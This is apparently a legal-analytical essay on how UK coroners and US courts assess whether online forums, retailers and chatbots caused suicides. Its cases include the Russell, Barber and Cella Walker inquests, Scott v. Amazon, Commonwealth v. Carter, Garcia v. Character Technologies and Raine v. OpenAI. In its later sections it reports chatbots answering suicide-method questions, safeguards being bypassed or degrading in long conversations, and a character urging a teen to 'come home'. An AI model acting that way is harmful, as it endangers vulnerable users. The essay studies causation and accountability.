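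A conclusion of suicide requires a deliberate act and an intention to die. Until a few years ago, coroners had to be sure of both beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard. That changed with the case of James Maughan, a prisoner who died in 2016. The coroner ruled that the jury could not safely reach a conclusion of suicide on that standard, but let them state in a narrative that he had probably intended to die. His brother challenged the narrative. The UK Supreme Court (2020), in *R (on the application of Maughan) v Her Majesty's Senior Coroner*, dismissed the challenge and applied the civil standard to both conclusions of suicide and narratives. Lady Arden, who gave the first judgment, reasoned that two standards in one inquest made the fact-finding inconsistent, that the criminal standard would leave suicides under-recorded, and that inquests investigate deaths rather than try crimes.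 The two dissenting judges thought the rules for inquests had already fixed the criminal standard, so only Parliament could change it.

By 2022, Walker needed to find only that Molly had more likely than not meant to die, and presumably he could not. He was surer that the posts had contributed to her death than that she had intended it. These views are consistent, because posts that deepened her hopelessness could have led her to harm herself whether or not she meant to die. His caution would not necessarily change the statistics either. According to the Chief Coroner's guidance, official figures count a death as intentional self-harm if the coroner's narrative clearly describes a deliberate self-inflicted act, even without proof that the person meant to die.

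Malay Mail (2023) reports that Molly Russell saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months. Of these, 2,100 (13 per cent, or eleven or twelve a day) concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Leigh Day, the family's solicitors, report in *Molly Russell's family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022) that an independent expert, Navin Venugopal, told the inquest the material would "certainly affect her" and had made her feel more hopeless. Meta's witness, Elizabeth Lagone, disagreed. She defended most of the posts as safe and as a way for people to express themselves, but conceded that two had broken Instagram's rules. Pinterest's witness admitted that his site had not been safe.

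Distress is an obvious confounder, since a depressed girl may look for depressing posts. Walker partly addressed this by finding that the platforms' algorithms had selected some of the material without Molly asking for it. But if an algorithm ranks posts by what a user has already lingered over, her distress still explains some of what it then showed her.

The coroner, Walker, found only that the content contributed to Molly's death. Her father went further, saying that she would probably still be alive if the content had really been safe, which is a claim that the content was a but-for cause.

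### Leo Barber and the forum

Leo Barber died on 28 November 2023, aged sixteen. He was living at home under the care of crisis mental health services after his condition deteriorated severely that summer and autumn. The inquest ended in September 2025, and the assistant coroner, Edmund Gritt (2025), gave his reasoning in *Leo Barber*, a short report addressed to Google. He is unusually candid about the report's gaps.

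Three months before his death, Leo opened an account on a forum whose members exchange information about suicide. Gritt thought Leo joined because he was already suicidal. Gritt saw no post that expressly incited or directly encouraged Leo to end his life. Five days before he died, Leo posted about his intention. The replies discouraged the method he had mentioned but not the decision. Gritt thought one reply, which referred to the instinct to survive, could well have provoked him. For someone so vulnerable, the forum was a place to find "collective approval". Gritt concluded that exposure to the forum "probably would have acted to reinforce his decision" and had therefore contributed to his death.

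The phrase "would have acted" describes the effect that such a forum tends to have on a person like Leo, and Gritt then applies it to Leo himself. He cites no research on how such forums affect their users, and says his findings are based on evidence from Leo's parents and the police. His inference therefore rests on what he saw of the forum, on Leo's condition and on ordinary knowledge of how people respond to approval.

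Coroners may not refuse to infer what would otherwise have happened merely because it cannot be observed. In a domestic abuse case summarised by Mondaq, a legal news site, a coroner said that "it simply cannot be known" whether an earlier arrest would have prevented a death. The Court of Appeal held that he had applied too high a standard and should have asked what was probable.

Reinforcing a decision contributes to a death only if the person might otherwise have wavered or waited. If Leo was certain to act that night whatever anybody wrote, the forum's approval may have changed how he felt but not what he did. Garden Court North's *Inquest into self-inflicted death of 16-year-old Leo Barber finds missed opportunity* (2025), an account by his family's barristers' chambers, reports that he left the house alone in the early hours of 23 November, five days before his death. His father noticed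 and telephoned him, and Leo was home within ten minutes. His return, which Gritt does not use in his report, suggests that Leo was not certain to act and was probably still open to influence, for better or worse.

The coroner's formal record contains another finding that points the same way. Clinicians did not carry out a structured risk assessment after the incident on 23 November. Had they done so, the coroner found, Leo "would probably not have died when he did". This is a but-for finding, including the qualification about timing, and it stands beside the weaker finding that the forum contributed. The two are compatible, since a death can have both causes. And if an assessment would probably have kept Leo alive, his death that week was not inevitable. (An assessment might have worked through closer supervision, though, without changing his mind at all.)

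Gritt's remark that the replies left the decision unchallenged suggests that he is comparing them with what a worried friend would have written, though he does not say so. They look very bad by that standard. They are harder to judge against no reply at all, since a post that argues against a method might conceivably delay someone. In Leo's case the replies evidently did not change how he died, so any effect must have been on his decision to end his life. He might also have found another forum if this one had not existed.

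Leo's posts showed that he had read other material on the site, but Gritt had no evidence of what it was. It could have included outright encouragement, which would strengthen the finding, or messages from people who had recovered, which would weaken it. On the evidence Gritt had, "more than minimal" seems a reasonable conclusion. It would be much harder to defend a finding that Leo would have lived if he had never opened the account.

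### What Google did not provide

Gritt had issued a notice to Ofcom, the communications regulator, asking it to use its power under the Online Safety Act 2023 to obtain evidence from Google about Leo's online activity. Google provided no material under this procedure. Gritt understood Google's position to be that the American company holding the data was outside the jurisdiction and that American law forbade it to comply. He did not take a side on the legal question.

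The police could examine Leo's activity only because his parents supplied what they believed were his usernames and passwords. Gritt wrote that without this "happenstance" his investigation would have been "frustrated and incomplete". The finding about the forum therefore depended on his parents having his login details, which had no bearing on whether the forum did any harm. Without those details, the record might have mentioned only illness and missed care. So the number of inquests that blame online material depends partly on how many families can get into an account.

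Gritt included both the forum and the missing evidence in a prevention of future deaths report. Coroners once had discretion over whether to write such reports, but the 2009 Act made it a duty (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026). Carter (2026) explains in *What can be learnt from coroners' inquests and 'Prevention of Future Deaths'* that the duty applies when something in the investigation gives rise to a concern about a risk of other deaths and action should be taken to reduce that risk. The risk need not have caused the death under investigation. Google's failure to hand over data in 2025, for example, did not contribute to a death in 2023. A prevention report sent to a company is therefore not in itself a finding about cause.

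Recipients have 56 days to reply, and must either describe what they will do or explain why they propose no action. Google (2025) replied on 3 December, a day before the deadline. It noted that Gritt had not suggested that Leo found the forum through Google Search, and that only the forum's operator decides who can register. It also said it had told Ofcom that it could not comply with any formal notice for the data, "if one had been issued". This implies that Ofcom never sent one, and that Google had ruled out compliance in advance. Google cited the US Stored Communications Act, which it said prohibits the disclosure of stored content with limited exceptions, none of which was thought to apply.

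Google listed other ways to obtain a dead user's data. Users can name somebody to receive parts of it, relatives can apply for an American court order, and police can use treaty channels in criminal cases. A coroner can't use any of these, and the first works only if the user, in this case a sixteen-year-old, named somebody before he died. Google added that it was discussing access for coroners and families with Ofcom and the government.

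It isn't clear how much Google's records would have settled. They might have shown when Leo visited the forum and whether he had also searched for help, but probably not everything that other members wrote to him. Still, the dates alone would have been useful, because they could have shown whether he began visiting more often before his condition worsened or only afterwards.

In the Russell inquest, the problem was Meta's delay in disclosing evidence. Leigh Day say that Meta took until August 2022, less than a month before the hearing and nearly five years after Molly died, to hand over more than 1,200 posts she had engaged with, including some of the most distressing material. The coroner sent his prevention report, *Molly Russell* (Walker, 2022), to Meta, Pinterest, Snap, Twitter and the responsible government department, and all five replied. According to Malay Mail, he had urged a review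 of the algorithms, and Molly's father was disappointed with the response, seeing no "significant change in direction" at Meta. The law requires a company to reply to a coroner but not to follow the coroner's suggestions.

### Luca Cella Walker and ChatGPT

Luca Cella Walker, a sixteen-year-old from Hampshire, died on 4 May 2025. The evidence at his inquest in Winchester included a ChatGPT conversation from within hours of his death, which Gritt never had. According to the Guardian's *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT for 'most successful' way to take his life* (2026), police detective Garry Knight told the hearing on 31 March 2026 that Luca had asked ChatGPT for information about suicide at about half past midnight and that it had answered. Knight said that the program was built to suggest organisations such as Samaritans, but that Luca had got past this.

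The court also heard that a culture of "bully or be bullied" at Luca's former school had helped shape his difficulties. His parents had known nothing about them and called them an "invisible battle". An inquiry that relied on interviews with his parents would have missed the conversation.

The coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, said Luca had clearly been asking for specifics. He said ChatGPT seemed to show some concern about why he was asking, but that this "certainly doesn't stop the conversation". He also expressed concern about the impact of AI software.

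None of these remarks is a finding that ChatGPT contributed to Luca's death. Under the Chief Coroner's guidance, coroners first find the facts, then distil from them how the person died, and finally record a conclusion that follows. Wilkinson's comment about what Luca asked belongs at most to the first stage. A finding about cause would need the further judgement that the replies probably made a more than minimal contribution. The place to look for such a finding is the Record of Inquest, a public document that anyone can normally inspect at the coroner's office. Newspaper accounts tend to mix up what witnesses said, what the coroner said and what the coroner found, and a headline that a boy died "after" asking ChatGPT something gives only the order of events.

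The evidence that ChatGPT contributed is better than the evidence about the forum in one respect, because the investigators had the replies and knew that Luca had received them. The timing leaves little room for later influences, but somebody who asks such questions at that hour is probably already close to a decision. The case for a contribution would therefore have to rest on the information ChatGPT gave, or on its failure to interrupt him, more than on any encouragement. If he could have found the same facts with a quick search, the information may have made no difference. But a reply that ended the exchange and pressed him to wake his parents might have got him through the night, even if the facts were easy to find elsewhere.

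According to the Guardian, Wilkinson felt unable to act on his concern because of the growing scope of AI. This reason is puzzling, at least as reported, because the scale of a problem is normally a reason to report it. The duty to write a prevention report requires only that action should be taken and that the recipient may have the power to take it, and the company that runs ChatGPT would seem to qualify.

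Still, most suicides do not lead to such a report. The Office for National Statistics analysed 164 prevention reports about suicides from 2021 and 2022, of which 96 came from 2021. About 5,000 suicides are registered in England and Wales each year, so that is roughly one report for every fifty deaths. Some reports may also be unpublished, since the Chief Coroner publishes them only "in most cases", according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*. Finding no report that names a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that coroners have written none, and even weaker evidence that they have had no cause for concern.

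### Charlotte Leader's last messages

Charlotte Leader, 23, lived alone in Bolton. Police found her body in her flat on 6 August 2025, about a year after she died. JOE, a British news site, reports that the only conversations on her phone were with ChatGPT, which she had asked for help. In the last exchange, on 30 July 2024, she told it she had got food she did not want, and it replied that she sounded conflicted.

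The inquest does not support building a story around this. The pathologist had difficulty examining the woman's remains because of the time that had passed. Police found no suggestion that she had meant to take her own life, according to LADbible's *Woman's body found by police in her flat a year after she died*. The coroner recorded an open conclusion because the evidence was not enough to determine a cause of death.

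An open conclusion is final. The Chief Coroner's guidance discourages it unless no other conclusion is available, and describes it as the only one that requires no level of confidence, because it records only that the evidence was insufficient. It neither clears nor implicates ChatGPT. Without knowing what Charlotte died of, nobody can say what would have happened if ChatGPT had replied differently.

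Charlotte's last messages went to ChatGPT, but that is not evidence about what caused her death. If she wrote to nobody else, her last message would have gone there however she died. The messages do show that she was alive on 30 July 2024 and how isolated she was, but they had no known connection with how she died. Luca's conversation also came shortly before his death, but its subject matched what he did a few hours later.

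## Court rulings on whether suicide breaks the chain of causation

When an American court hears a claim for damages over a suicide, it often must decide whether the dead person's own act relieves everyone else of liability. Courts traditionally held that it does, and courts in many states still hold this. A coroner can find that a forum or a chatbot contributed to a suicide without deciding this question.

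Under what lawyers call the "suicide rule", suicide is a superseding cause, meaning a later act that ends an earlier actor's legal responsibility. The rule applies as a matter of law, so a judge can dismiss the claim before a jury hears it. It applies even if the earlier conduct made a difference, so a defendant could win while admitting that the person would have lived if it had not been negligent.

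### A voluntary act

*Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc*, a Washington Supreme Court case about four suicides, traces the state's rule on suicide and causation to a 1930 case. A cab had struck and badly injured Harvey Arsnow, who died by suicide shortly after his injury claim ended in a mistrial. His widow sued the cab company, arguing that the injuries had led to his death. The court rejected her claim, reasoning that a person who understands what he is doing and ends his life does so voluntarily, and that this new act breaks the chain of causation between the accident and the death. An earlier Washington decision had defined suicide as "a voluntary willful choice determined by a moderately intelligent mental power", and a court in the state still quoted that definition in 1996.

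One of the rule's two usual exceptions applied when the defendant's wrong had taken away the person's ability to choose. Arsnow's widow could have won by showing either that he acted in a delirium or frenzy, without realizing that he would probably die, or that he acted on an uncontrollable impulse from a mental condition his injuries had caused, but she could show neither.

The other exception covered defendants with a duty to prevent suicide, such as hospitals. In *Hunt v. King County* (1971), a hospital argued that a patient's suicide attempt superseded its negligence. The Washington Court of Appeals disagreed, because the hospital had known of the risk before it was careless, and that knowledge gave it a duty to protect him. If a defendant has a duty to prevent a suicide, it would be odd for the suicide to end their liability for failing to prevent it.

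Neither exception fits chatbots well. The first would suit a claim that a chatbot reinforced a delusion. But if the chatbot encouraged someone who was lucid and in despair, the company's defence would be stronger the more clearly that person was thinking. The second exception usually requires something like custody, which a chatbot company does not have over its users. Many chatbot claims would therefore fail under the old rule before anyone examined the chat log.

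The suicide rule dates from a time when a plaintiff in a Washington negligence case who was even slightly at fault recovered nothing, and a dead person's fault counted against the family. Since 1974, a state statute has instead reduced damages in proportion to fault, but the suicide rule survived. Justice Mungia, concurring in *Scott*, calls the rule an outlier because juries normally decide whether a later act was a superseding cause. Mungia also says that the rule is rooted in moral condemnation, and that courts in Tennessee and Ohio used it to dismiss claims over people who had taken their own lives after repeated abuse.

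### Scott v. Amazon

The four people in *Scott* were between 17 and 27 and died in 2020 and 2021 after using a product they had bought on Amazon's website. Their families sued in 2022 and 2023, alleging that the product had no legitimate household use in the form Amazon sold, and that Amazon had known since 2018 that people were buying it to end their lives. According to the families, Amazon's recommendation system still showed the product alongside other items that would assist a suicide, and Amazon deleted bereaved relatives' reviews warning about it. Two other online retailers had already withdrawn the product.

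No court has yet tested these allegations. Amazon asked for dismissal at the outset, when a Washington court must assume that the complaint is true. A judge may dismiss a case at that stage only if it is clear beyond reasonable doubt that no facts consistent with the complaint would justify recovery. The trial judge refused, and the Court of Appeals reversed that decision in 2024. It accepted that Amazon owed its customers reasonable care, but held that this did not make the company responsible for their self-harm. It read *Arsnow* as ruling out liability unless there was a special relationship or the suicide was not truly voluntary.

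On 19 February 2026, the Washington Supreme Court unanimously reinstated the claims in a majority opinion by Justice Whitener (2026). Amazon had argued that the state's 1981 product liability act bound the court to the law as it stood then, including *Arsnow*. Whitener rejected that argument and added that *Arsnow* would not decide the case anyway. Following *Hunt*, Whitener explained that suicide was not a reasonable risk of the careless driving in *Arsnow*, whereas the hospital in *Hunt* knew of the danger beforehand. The families alleged that Amazon also knew of the danger beforehand.

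That comparison is looser than the opinion suggests. The hospital knew that a particular patient was suicidal, while Amazon allegedly knew that some buyers of a particular product were. If the product had no household use, though, an order from a private customer was a warning sign. Most conversations with chatbots contain no such sign, but a user who types that he wants to die has given a more specific one than any of Amazon's customers did. *Scott* did not raise the question of whether a company "knows" what a user has told its software.

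Whitener separates duty from foreseeability. A judge decides whether a duty exists, and in Washington everyone must take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm from their acts. Foreseeability then limits how far the duty extends. A jury decides whether suicide was a foreseeable hazard of selling this product in this way, because that is a question of fact.

Amazon objected that no clear principle determines how much misuse obliges a retailer to stop selling a product, and that one report might be enough. Whitener replied that Amazon could still raise misuse as a defence and was overstating the effect of a ruling made so early in the case. That reply postpones the objection without answering it. The objection is fairly weak for a product with no household use, but it would be much stronger for a chatbot that people mostly use for homework and recipes.

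Whitener wrote that suicide is not, "as a matter of law", a superseding cause barring the families' claims. This means that a judge may not assume that suicide breaks the chain of causation, at least on facts like these, and that the families may try to prove their case. It does not mean that suicide never breaks the chain. The majority did not overrule *Arsnow*, but said that it "does not control here", so a Washington defendant who had no warning of a suicide risk could still invoke it.

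Mungia would have overruled it, and argues in a concurring opinion that people who end their lives act under the duress of pain they believe they cannot bear, so their decision is not legally voluntary and can never be a superseding cause. Mungia compares them to a prisoner who signs a confession to stop electric shocks, and who has a choice but does not sign voluntarily. The comparison is imperfect, because the people who want the confession cause the prisoner's pain, whereas a suicidal person's pain may have nothing to do with the defendant. Mungia would also let juries reduce damages for the dead person's share of fault, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that the act was involuntary.

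Another justice agreed with most of this but did not want to replace one blanket rule with another. In that justice's view, suicide is "not necessarily" voluntary and not necessarily a superseding cause, so a jury should decide in each case. This seems the better position, because people who die by suicide are in very different states of mind, and courts don't need a general theory of whether they choose it.

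A jury would still have to decide whether Amazon was careless, whether the deaths were foreseeable, and whether any of the four would have lived had Amazon acted differently. The last two questions are separate, because a company may foresee that some of its customers will die by suicide even though a particular customer would have died anyway. The allegation that other retailers had withdrawn the product is relevant to the last question, because it makes it less likely that the four would have bought it elsewhere.

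### Rulings in other courts

Three weeks later, the Ninth Circuit's *McCarthy v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026) applied *Scott* to a suit by two more families over the same product. The appeals court revived their claims, which a federal trial judge had dismissed. It held that, on the facts alleged, buying and using the product with the intent to die did not break the chain of causation. It also held that whether a better warning would have dissuaded one of the two young people was a question of fact. The decision is unpublished and does not set a precedent, and the judges expressed no view on whether the claims would succeed.

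Nevada's supreme court had already moved in the same direction in a malpractice case in June 2025. *Bourne vs. Valdes, M.D.* (Bergquist, 2025) reports that a trial judge had found that the patient's suicide ruled out liability as a matter of law. The supreme court refused to make the suicide rule a complete defence to malpractice, and Justice Lee, writing for the court, pointed out that it had never held that suicide automatically rules out liability. This was a smaller step than *Scott*, because a doctor, unlike a retailer, has taken on the care of a particular patient.

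Courts elsewhere have been slower to change. *Nevada Supreme Court abandons "suicide rule"*, an October 2025 post on a tort law blog, still describes the old rule as "the prevailing approach", although its author welcomes the growing number of courts that reject it. A case with the same chat history and the same evidence about what caused the death could therefore reach a jury in one state and fail at the first hearing in another.

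### Commonwealth v. Carter and the last instruction

Unlike Amazon, which sold a product, a chatbot supplies only words. The best-known American case about words alone is criminal. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (Kafker, 2019), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld Michelle Carter's conviction for involuntary manslaughter. Carter was seventeen when her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, who was eighteen, died by suicide in July 2014. They lived in different towns and seldom met, but they texted constantly, often about his suicidal thoughts. At first she urged him to get professional help. After he refused, she began helping him plan his death and scolded him when he put it off.

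On the night Roy died, he and Carter spoke by phone twice during the attempt, for more than forty minutes each time. Nobody recorded the calls. Two months later, Carter texted a friend that Roy had become frightened and stopped the attempt, and that she had told him to go back.

Lawrence Moniz, the judge who tried the case without a jury, found that Carter's conduct in the two weeks before Roy's suicide was reckless, but that the prosecution had not proved it caused his death. Roy had done his own research and preparation, and he broke what Moniz called the "chain of self-causation" when he stopped partway through. Moniz attributed the death to Carter's instruction to resume, together with her failure to call for help or tell him to stop.

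The last instruction mattered because there was unusually good evidence of what Roy would have done without it. He had attempted suicide several times before, each time giving up or seeking rescue, and he had stopped again on the final night. Leo Barber's return home five days before his death is weaker evidence of the same kind, because nobody recorded what he had meant to do when he left.

Moniz thought it irrelevant that Roy might have tried again later and succeeded. He cited a Massachusetts case from 1816, in which a prisoner had allegedly urged the man in the next cell to kill himself. The man did so about six hours before his scheduled execution. The jury acquitted the prisoner, but the court had instructed jurors that causing a suicide by advising it could be homicide even if the victim had only hours to live.

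The distinction between the texts and the telephone call is not clear-cut. If Roy obeyed only because Carter had spent two weeks wearing down his resistance, the texts also helped cause his death. Moniz used them to establish what Carter knew about Roy's fears. His finding that the prosecution had not proved the texts were a cause also reflects the criminal standard of proof. A civil jury could have decided from the same messages that they probably contributed.

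The *Michelle Carter Appeal Brief* disputes the causal finding, arguing that Roy caused his own death, that Carter's text to the friend did not prove she had given the instruction, and that nothing showed he would have lived if she had called for help. Kafker answered that the law requires only some evidence, apart from a confession, that the crime was real. In this case, that evidence was the death, the earlier texts and the telephone records.

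That may satisfy the legal rule, and the judge was entitled to believe Carter, but it does not make her confession reliable. The records show that the two were talking, but not what they said. Two days before Roy died, Carter told friends he was missing when she knew he was not, and the prosecution argued that she did this to get their attention. A historian might be more cautious than the judge, because the most important fact in the case rests largely on Carter's word and she had recently lied to her friends about the same subject.

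The defence also complained that Moniz never expressly found that Carter's words were coercive. The same court had allowed the prosecution to go ahead in 2016, saying that words could cause a suicide by overcoming a person's will to live. Kafker held that Moniz's finding about that moment included coercion, meaning that Carter overpowered Roy's will. The court called legal causation in suicide "an incredibly complex inquiry". It rejected Carter's free-speech defence because she was being punished for reckless words that caused a death. It distinguished her conduct from general discussion of suicide and from conversations with terminally ill adults about the end of life.

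*Carter* therefore keeps the rule that a voluntary suicide breaks the chain, but finds that this suicide was not voluntary because another person had taken over the decision. *Scott* did not require that kind of control, and nobody claimed that Amazon had overpowered its customers' wills. A family suing a chatbot company for negligence in a state that follows *Scott* would not need to show that the chatbot had such power over the user, though evidence of it would help. A chat log would also probably give the family better evidence of the last exchange than Moniz had.

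### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. For ten months he had used Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarises Garcia's allegations about how the app led to Sewell's death. She alleged that he became addicted to it within a couple of months, spent more time alone, left his basketball team and did worse at school. He had romantic and sexual conversations with characters from a television fantasy series, and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of them. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but, not knowing about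 the app, blamed social media. On 23 February his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told the character that he could "come home right now". The character asked him to do so, and he died soon afterwards.

Unlike most such cases, this one has a start date that can be identified, and the teenager's decline came after it. But he might have withdrawn to the app because he was already becoming unwell, and losing his phone may also have affected him. In an earlier message, he promised the character that he would keep living and trying to get back to her. A defence lawyer could argue that the attachment was keeping him alive. Garcia's lawyers could answer that it had led him to think of death as a way to be with her, which would explain the last exchange.

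On its face, the character's final reply answers a line of role-play, unlike Carter's instruction, and Sewell had not broken off an attempt. To show that the reply made a difference, Garcia would have needed evidence that Sewell was still undecided when he wrote, or a broader argument that months of conversation had brought him to that point.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, taking the allegations as true without deciding whether they were. Her reasoning on duty resembles the later reasoning in *Scott*. Florida law does not normally hold a defendant liable for another person's suicide without a legal duty, and Garcia conceded that the companies had no physical custody of her son. Conway found a duty anyway, because releasing the app had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that the defendants were in a position to control.

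Conway also held that the app was a product so far as the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, let them exclude indecent content or give them a way to report problems, and that its characters imitated human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of such defects. This causal claim is more plausible for some defects than for others. An effective age check might have kept Sewell off the app altogether, but removing mannerisms such as saying "uhm" might not have made the characters any less attractive to him.

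Conway discussed proximate cause directly only in addressing the claim that the companies had failed to warn of the app's dangers. Such a claim fails if the plaintiff ignored the warning or already knew of the risk. Garcia had pleaded that she would have kept her son off the app and sought more help if she had known how dangerous it was, and Conway found this sufficient at that stage. Conway did not rule on whether his suicide was a superseding cause. She also was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech that the Constitution protects.

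Reports that a court had found Character.AI responsible for Sewell's death would therefore be wrong. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a sceptical blog post on the ruling, suggests that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs "false hope". That prediction was never tested, because the parties agreed in January 2026 to settle the case along with four similar ones. As a result, no jury heard experts argue over whether Sewell's illness or his attachment to the app came first. A company may settle because it expects to lose on causation or because it wants to avoid a public trial, so the agreement is not evidence that the chatbot caused the death.

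### One chat history and two deaths

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut and then killed himself. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT. That December, the executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, and the administrator of Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court. The state case is now one of the coordinated ChatGPT cases. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that his family was spying on him and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. The estate also alleges in its complaint that the deaths would not have occurred "but for" his relationship with ChatGPT.

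OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the second suit because it largely overlapped with the first. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one. One reason was that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused the killing may be a separate question from whether it did so in a way that caused the suicide. What the companies knew about the risk of a user attacking someone might also differ from what they knew about the risk of a user harming himself. Seeborg decided only whether the two lawsuits could proceed at the same time, and he made no finding about the cause of either death.

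He was right to separate the two deaths. A belief that Soelberg's mother was trying to kill him would explain an attack on her more directly than it explains his suicide. Soelberg might have killed himself because of the same delusions, or because he had just killed her. In the second case, ChatGPT could still be a but-for cause of his death, but only through its role in hers, and an investigator would look for different things in the log.

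The old suicide rule would also affect the two claims differently. Soelberg's estate could try to use the exception for a mental condition that the defendant's wrong produced, while his mother's estate would not need it, because she did not take her own life. To use the exception, his estate would have to show that ChatGPT produced his condition, or at least made it much worse. In its complaint, his estate says that he was "more than ready to believe" in the delusional world. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* adds that, according to the complaint, he had divorced in 2018 and had struggled with alcohol. OpenAI could cite these facts as evidence that he was already ill, though his estate could use them to show how little encouragement he needed.

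## Raine v. OpenAI: two readings of one chat history

Matthew and Maria Raine's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on a dated copy of the messages their son and a chatbot exchanged over seven months, a record the Dutch interviewers never had. The two sides draw opposite conclusions from it about why he died.

Adam Raine was sixteen and lived in California. He began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and Spanish, and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. The Independent reports that his parents spent ten days reading thousands of messages, and that his father said, "He would be here but for ChatGPT."

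The parents sued in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. In the original *Complaint*, the family's lawyers, Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues (2025), blamed the design of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. They alleged that its memory for personal details, human-like manner and constant validation made users dependent on it. In October they filed a *First Amended Complaint* (2025), which adds near the start the allegation that OpenAI had twice relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide. The lawyers plead that these defects were a "substantial factor" in Adam's death, a phrase from the California jury instruction.

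According to the family, Adam told ChatGPT in late autumn that he felt nothing after the deaths of his dog and his grandmother. In December he wrote that he found the possibility of suicide calming. By January he and ChatGPT were discussing methods, and he reported four suicide attempts between 22 March and 4 April. No court has tested these allegations.

### What the two sides count

According to the *First Amended Complaint*, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, six times as often. OpenAI's moderation system, software that scores text and images for worrying content, allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50 per cent and 23 above 90 per cent. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than twenty a week in April.

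These counts are weaker evidence than they look. ChatGPT's replies tend to be longer than users' messages, and each referral to the American crisis line by its full name, the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, would have added to ChatGPT's total. More than half of the flagged messages (196 of 377) scored 50 per cent or less. The lawyers also allege that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April. If so, his use grew about as fast as the flags, and the flagged share of his messages may hardly have changed. A steady share wouldn't clear ChatGPT, because the family also blames it for the growth in his use.

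The picture also depends on whether one counts messages or conversations. If 300 messages a day was typical in April, twenty flags a week is about one message in a hundred, but the lawyers also state that 67 per cent of Adam's conversations included mental health themes.

They do not explain how they obtained the scores. OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so someone could have run the messages through it after his death. The scores would then show what the software could detect, but not what OpenAI knew in the spring of 2025.

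In its answer to the lawsuit, filed on 25 November 2025 and quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times". The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reports that a Washington Post analysis of account data from the family's lawyers found 74 warnings against suicide. Both figures may be right, since a suggestion to talk to a trusted adult is a referral but not necessarily a warning.

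### OpenAI's answer and the family's reply

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and relies on what Adam wrote. According to Insurance Journal, he told ChatGPT that for years before he first used it, he had shown several significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that he described repeated "cries for help, which he said were ignored". This suggests that other people had chances to intervene and did not.

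The company also argues that he broke its terms of use. Radio Royal reports that OpenAI said he should not have used ChatGPT without a parent's consent or for self-harm, and should not have bypassed its safeguards. OpenAI said that to the extent that anything "caused" the death, his misuse did so "in whole or in part". According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company also cited a provision under which users agree not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth.

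The misuse argument is about responsibility rather than causation. Misusing ChatGPT could have harmed Adam only through its replies, so if the replies made no difference, the misuse didn't either. OpenAI may plead inconsistent defences, so it can argue both that ChatGPT did not cause the death and that Adam was at fault if it did. But breaking the terms of use is not evidence that he would have died without ChatGPT. It is also hard to call a sixteen-year-old's use unforeseeable if, as the family alleges, ChatGPT's memory had stored his age.

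Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called OpenAI's answer "disturbing" and said Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* prints a longer version of his reply, in which he said OpenAI had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life.

On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published a statement that helps their case, saying that some safeguards might not work in longer conversations (Los Angeles Times, 2025). The family's lawyers quote the company as saying that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as an exchange grows. They also cite a document OpenAI published on 7 August, nearly three weeks earlier, in which GPT-4o passed all the single-question tests on self-harm instructions but only 73.5 per cent of the tests that used longer dialogues. This is good evidence that GPT-4o could fail in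 the way alleged, but it doesn't show that such a failure changed what Adam did.

The family does not entirely welcome the statement. Its lawyers call the talk of degradation a distraction, saying that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. They instead blame a deliberate rule change. ChatGPT should be compared with a chatbot whose safeguards last if its own wore out over time, or with one under the old rules if OpenAI removed them.

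Outsiders cannot yet check either reading in full, because the public has only the parts of the chat log that each party selected. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI called the family's excerpts "selective" and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. It added in December that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed.

### Information

The allegation that ChatGPT supplied information is the easiest to trace. Adam made his first reported attempt within about a day of an exchange in which ChatGPT allegedly answered detailed questions, and his parents allege that he died by a method it had described. An investigator could look for a detail that appears first in a ChatGPT reply, then in Adam's messages, and then in what he did. That would show that he used the information, but not that he needed ChatGPT to get it.

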